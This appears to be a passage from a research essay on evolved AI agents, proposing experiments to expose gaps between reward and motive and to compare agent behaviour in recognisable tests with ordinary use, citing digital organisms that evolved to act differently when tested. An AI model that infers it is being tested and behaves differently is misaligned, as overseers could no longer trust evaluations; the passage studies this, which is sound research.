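A tone detector has no aims, so evidence about aims has to come from agents. Researchers could look for the gap between reward and motive by evolving many agents under the same rule and then placing them in situations where different motives would lead to different actions. For the support agent, one such situation could be a customer whose problem takes an hour to solve. Researchers cannot detect this gap from benchmark scores like those in the table of Gödel machines, because the scores record only whether each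 task succeeded.

How agents behave under observation also needs direct study. The digital organisms that evolved to act differently when tested did not understand what a test was. A language-model agent can read its instructions and logs, and may be able to work out from them that it is being tested. To find out whether selection makes agents more likely to use that information, researchers would need to compare their behaviour in recognisable tests with their behaviour in ordinary use.
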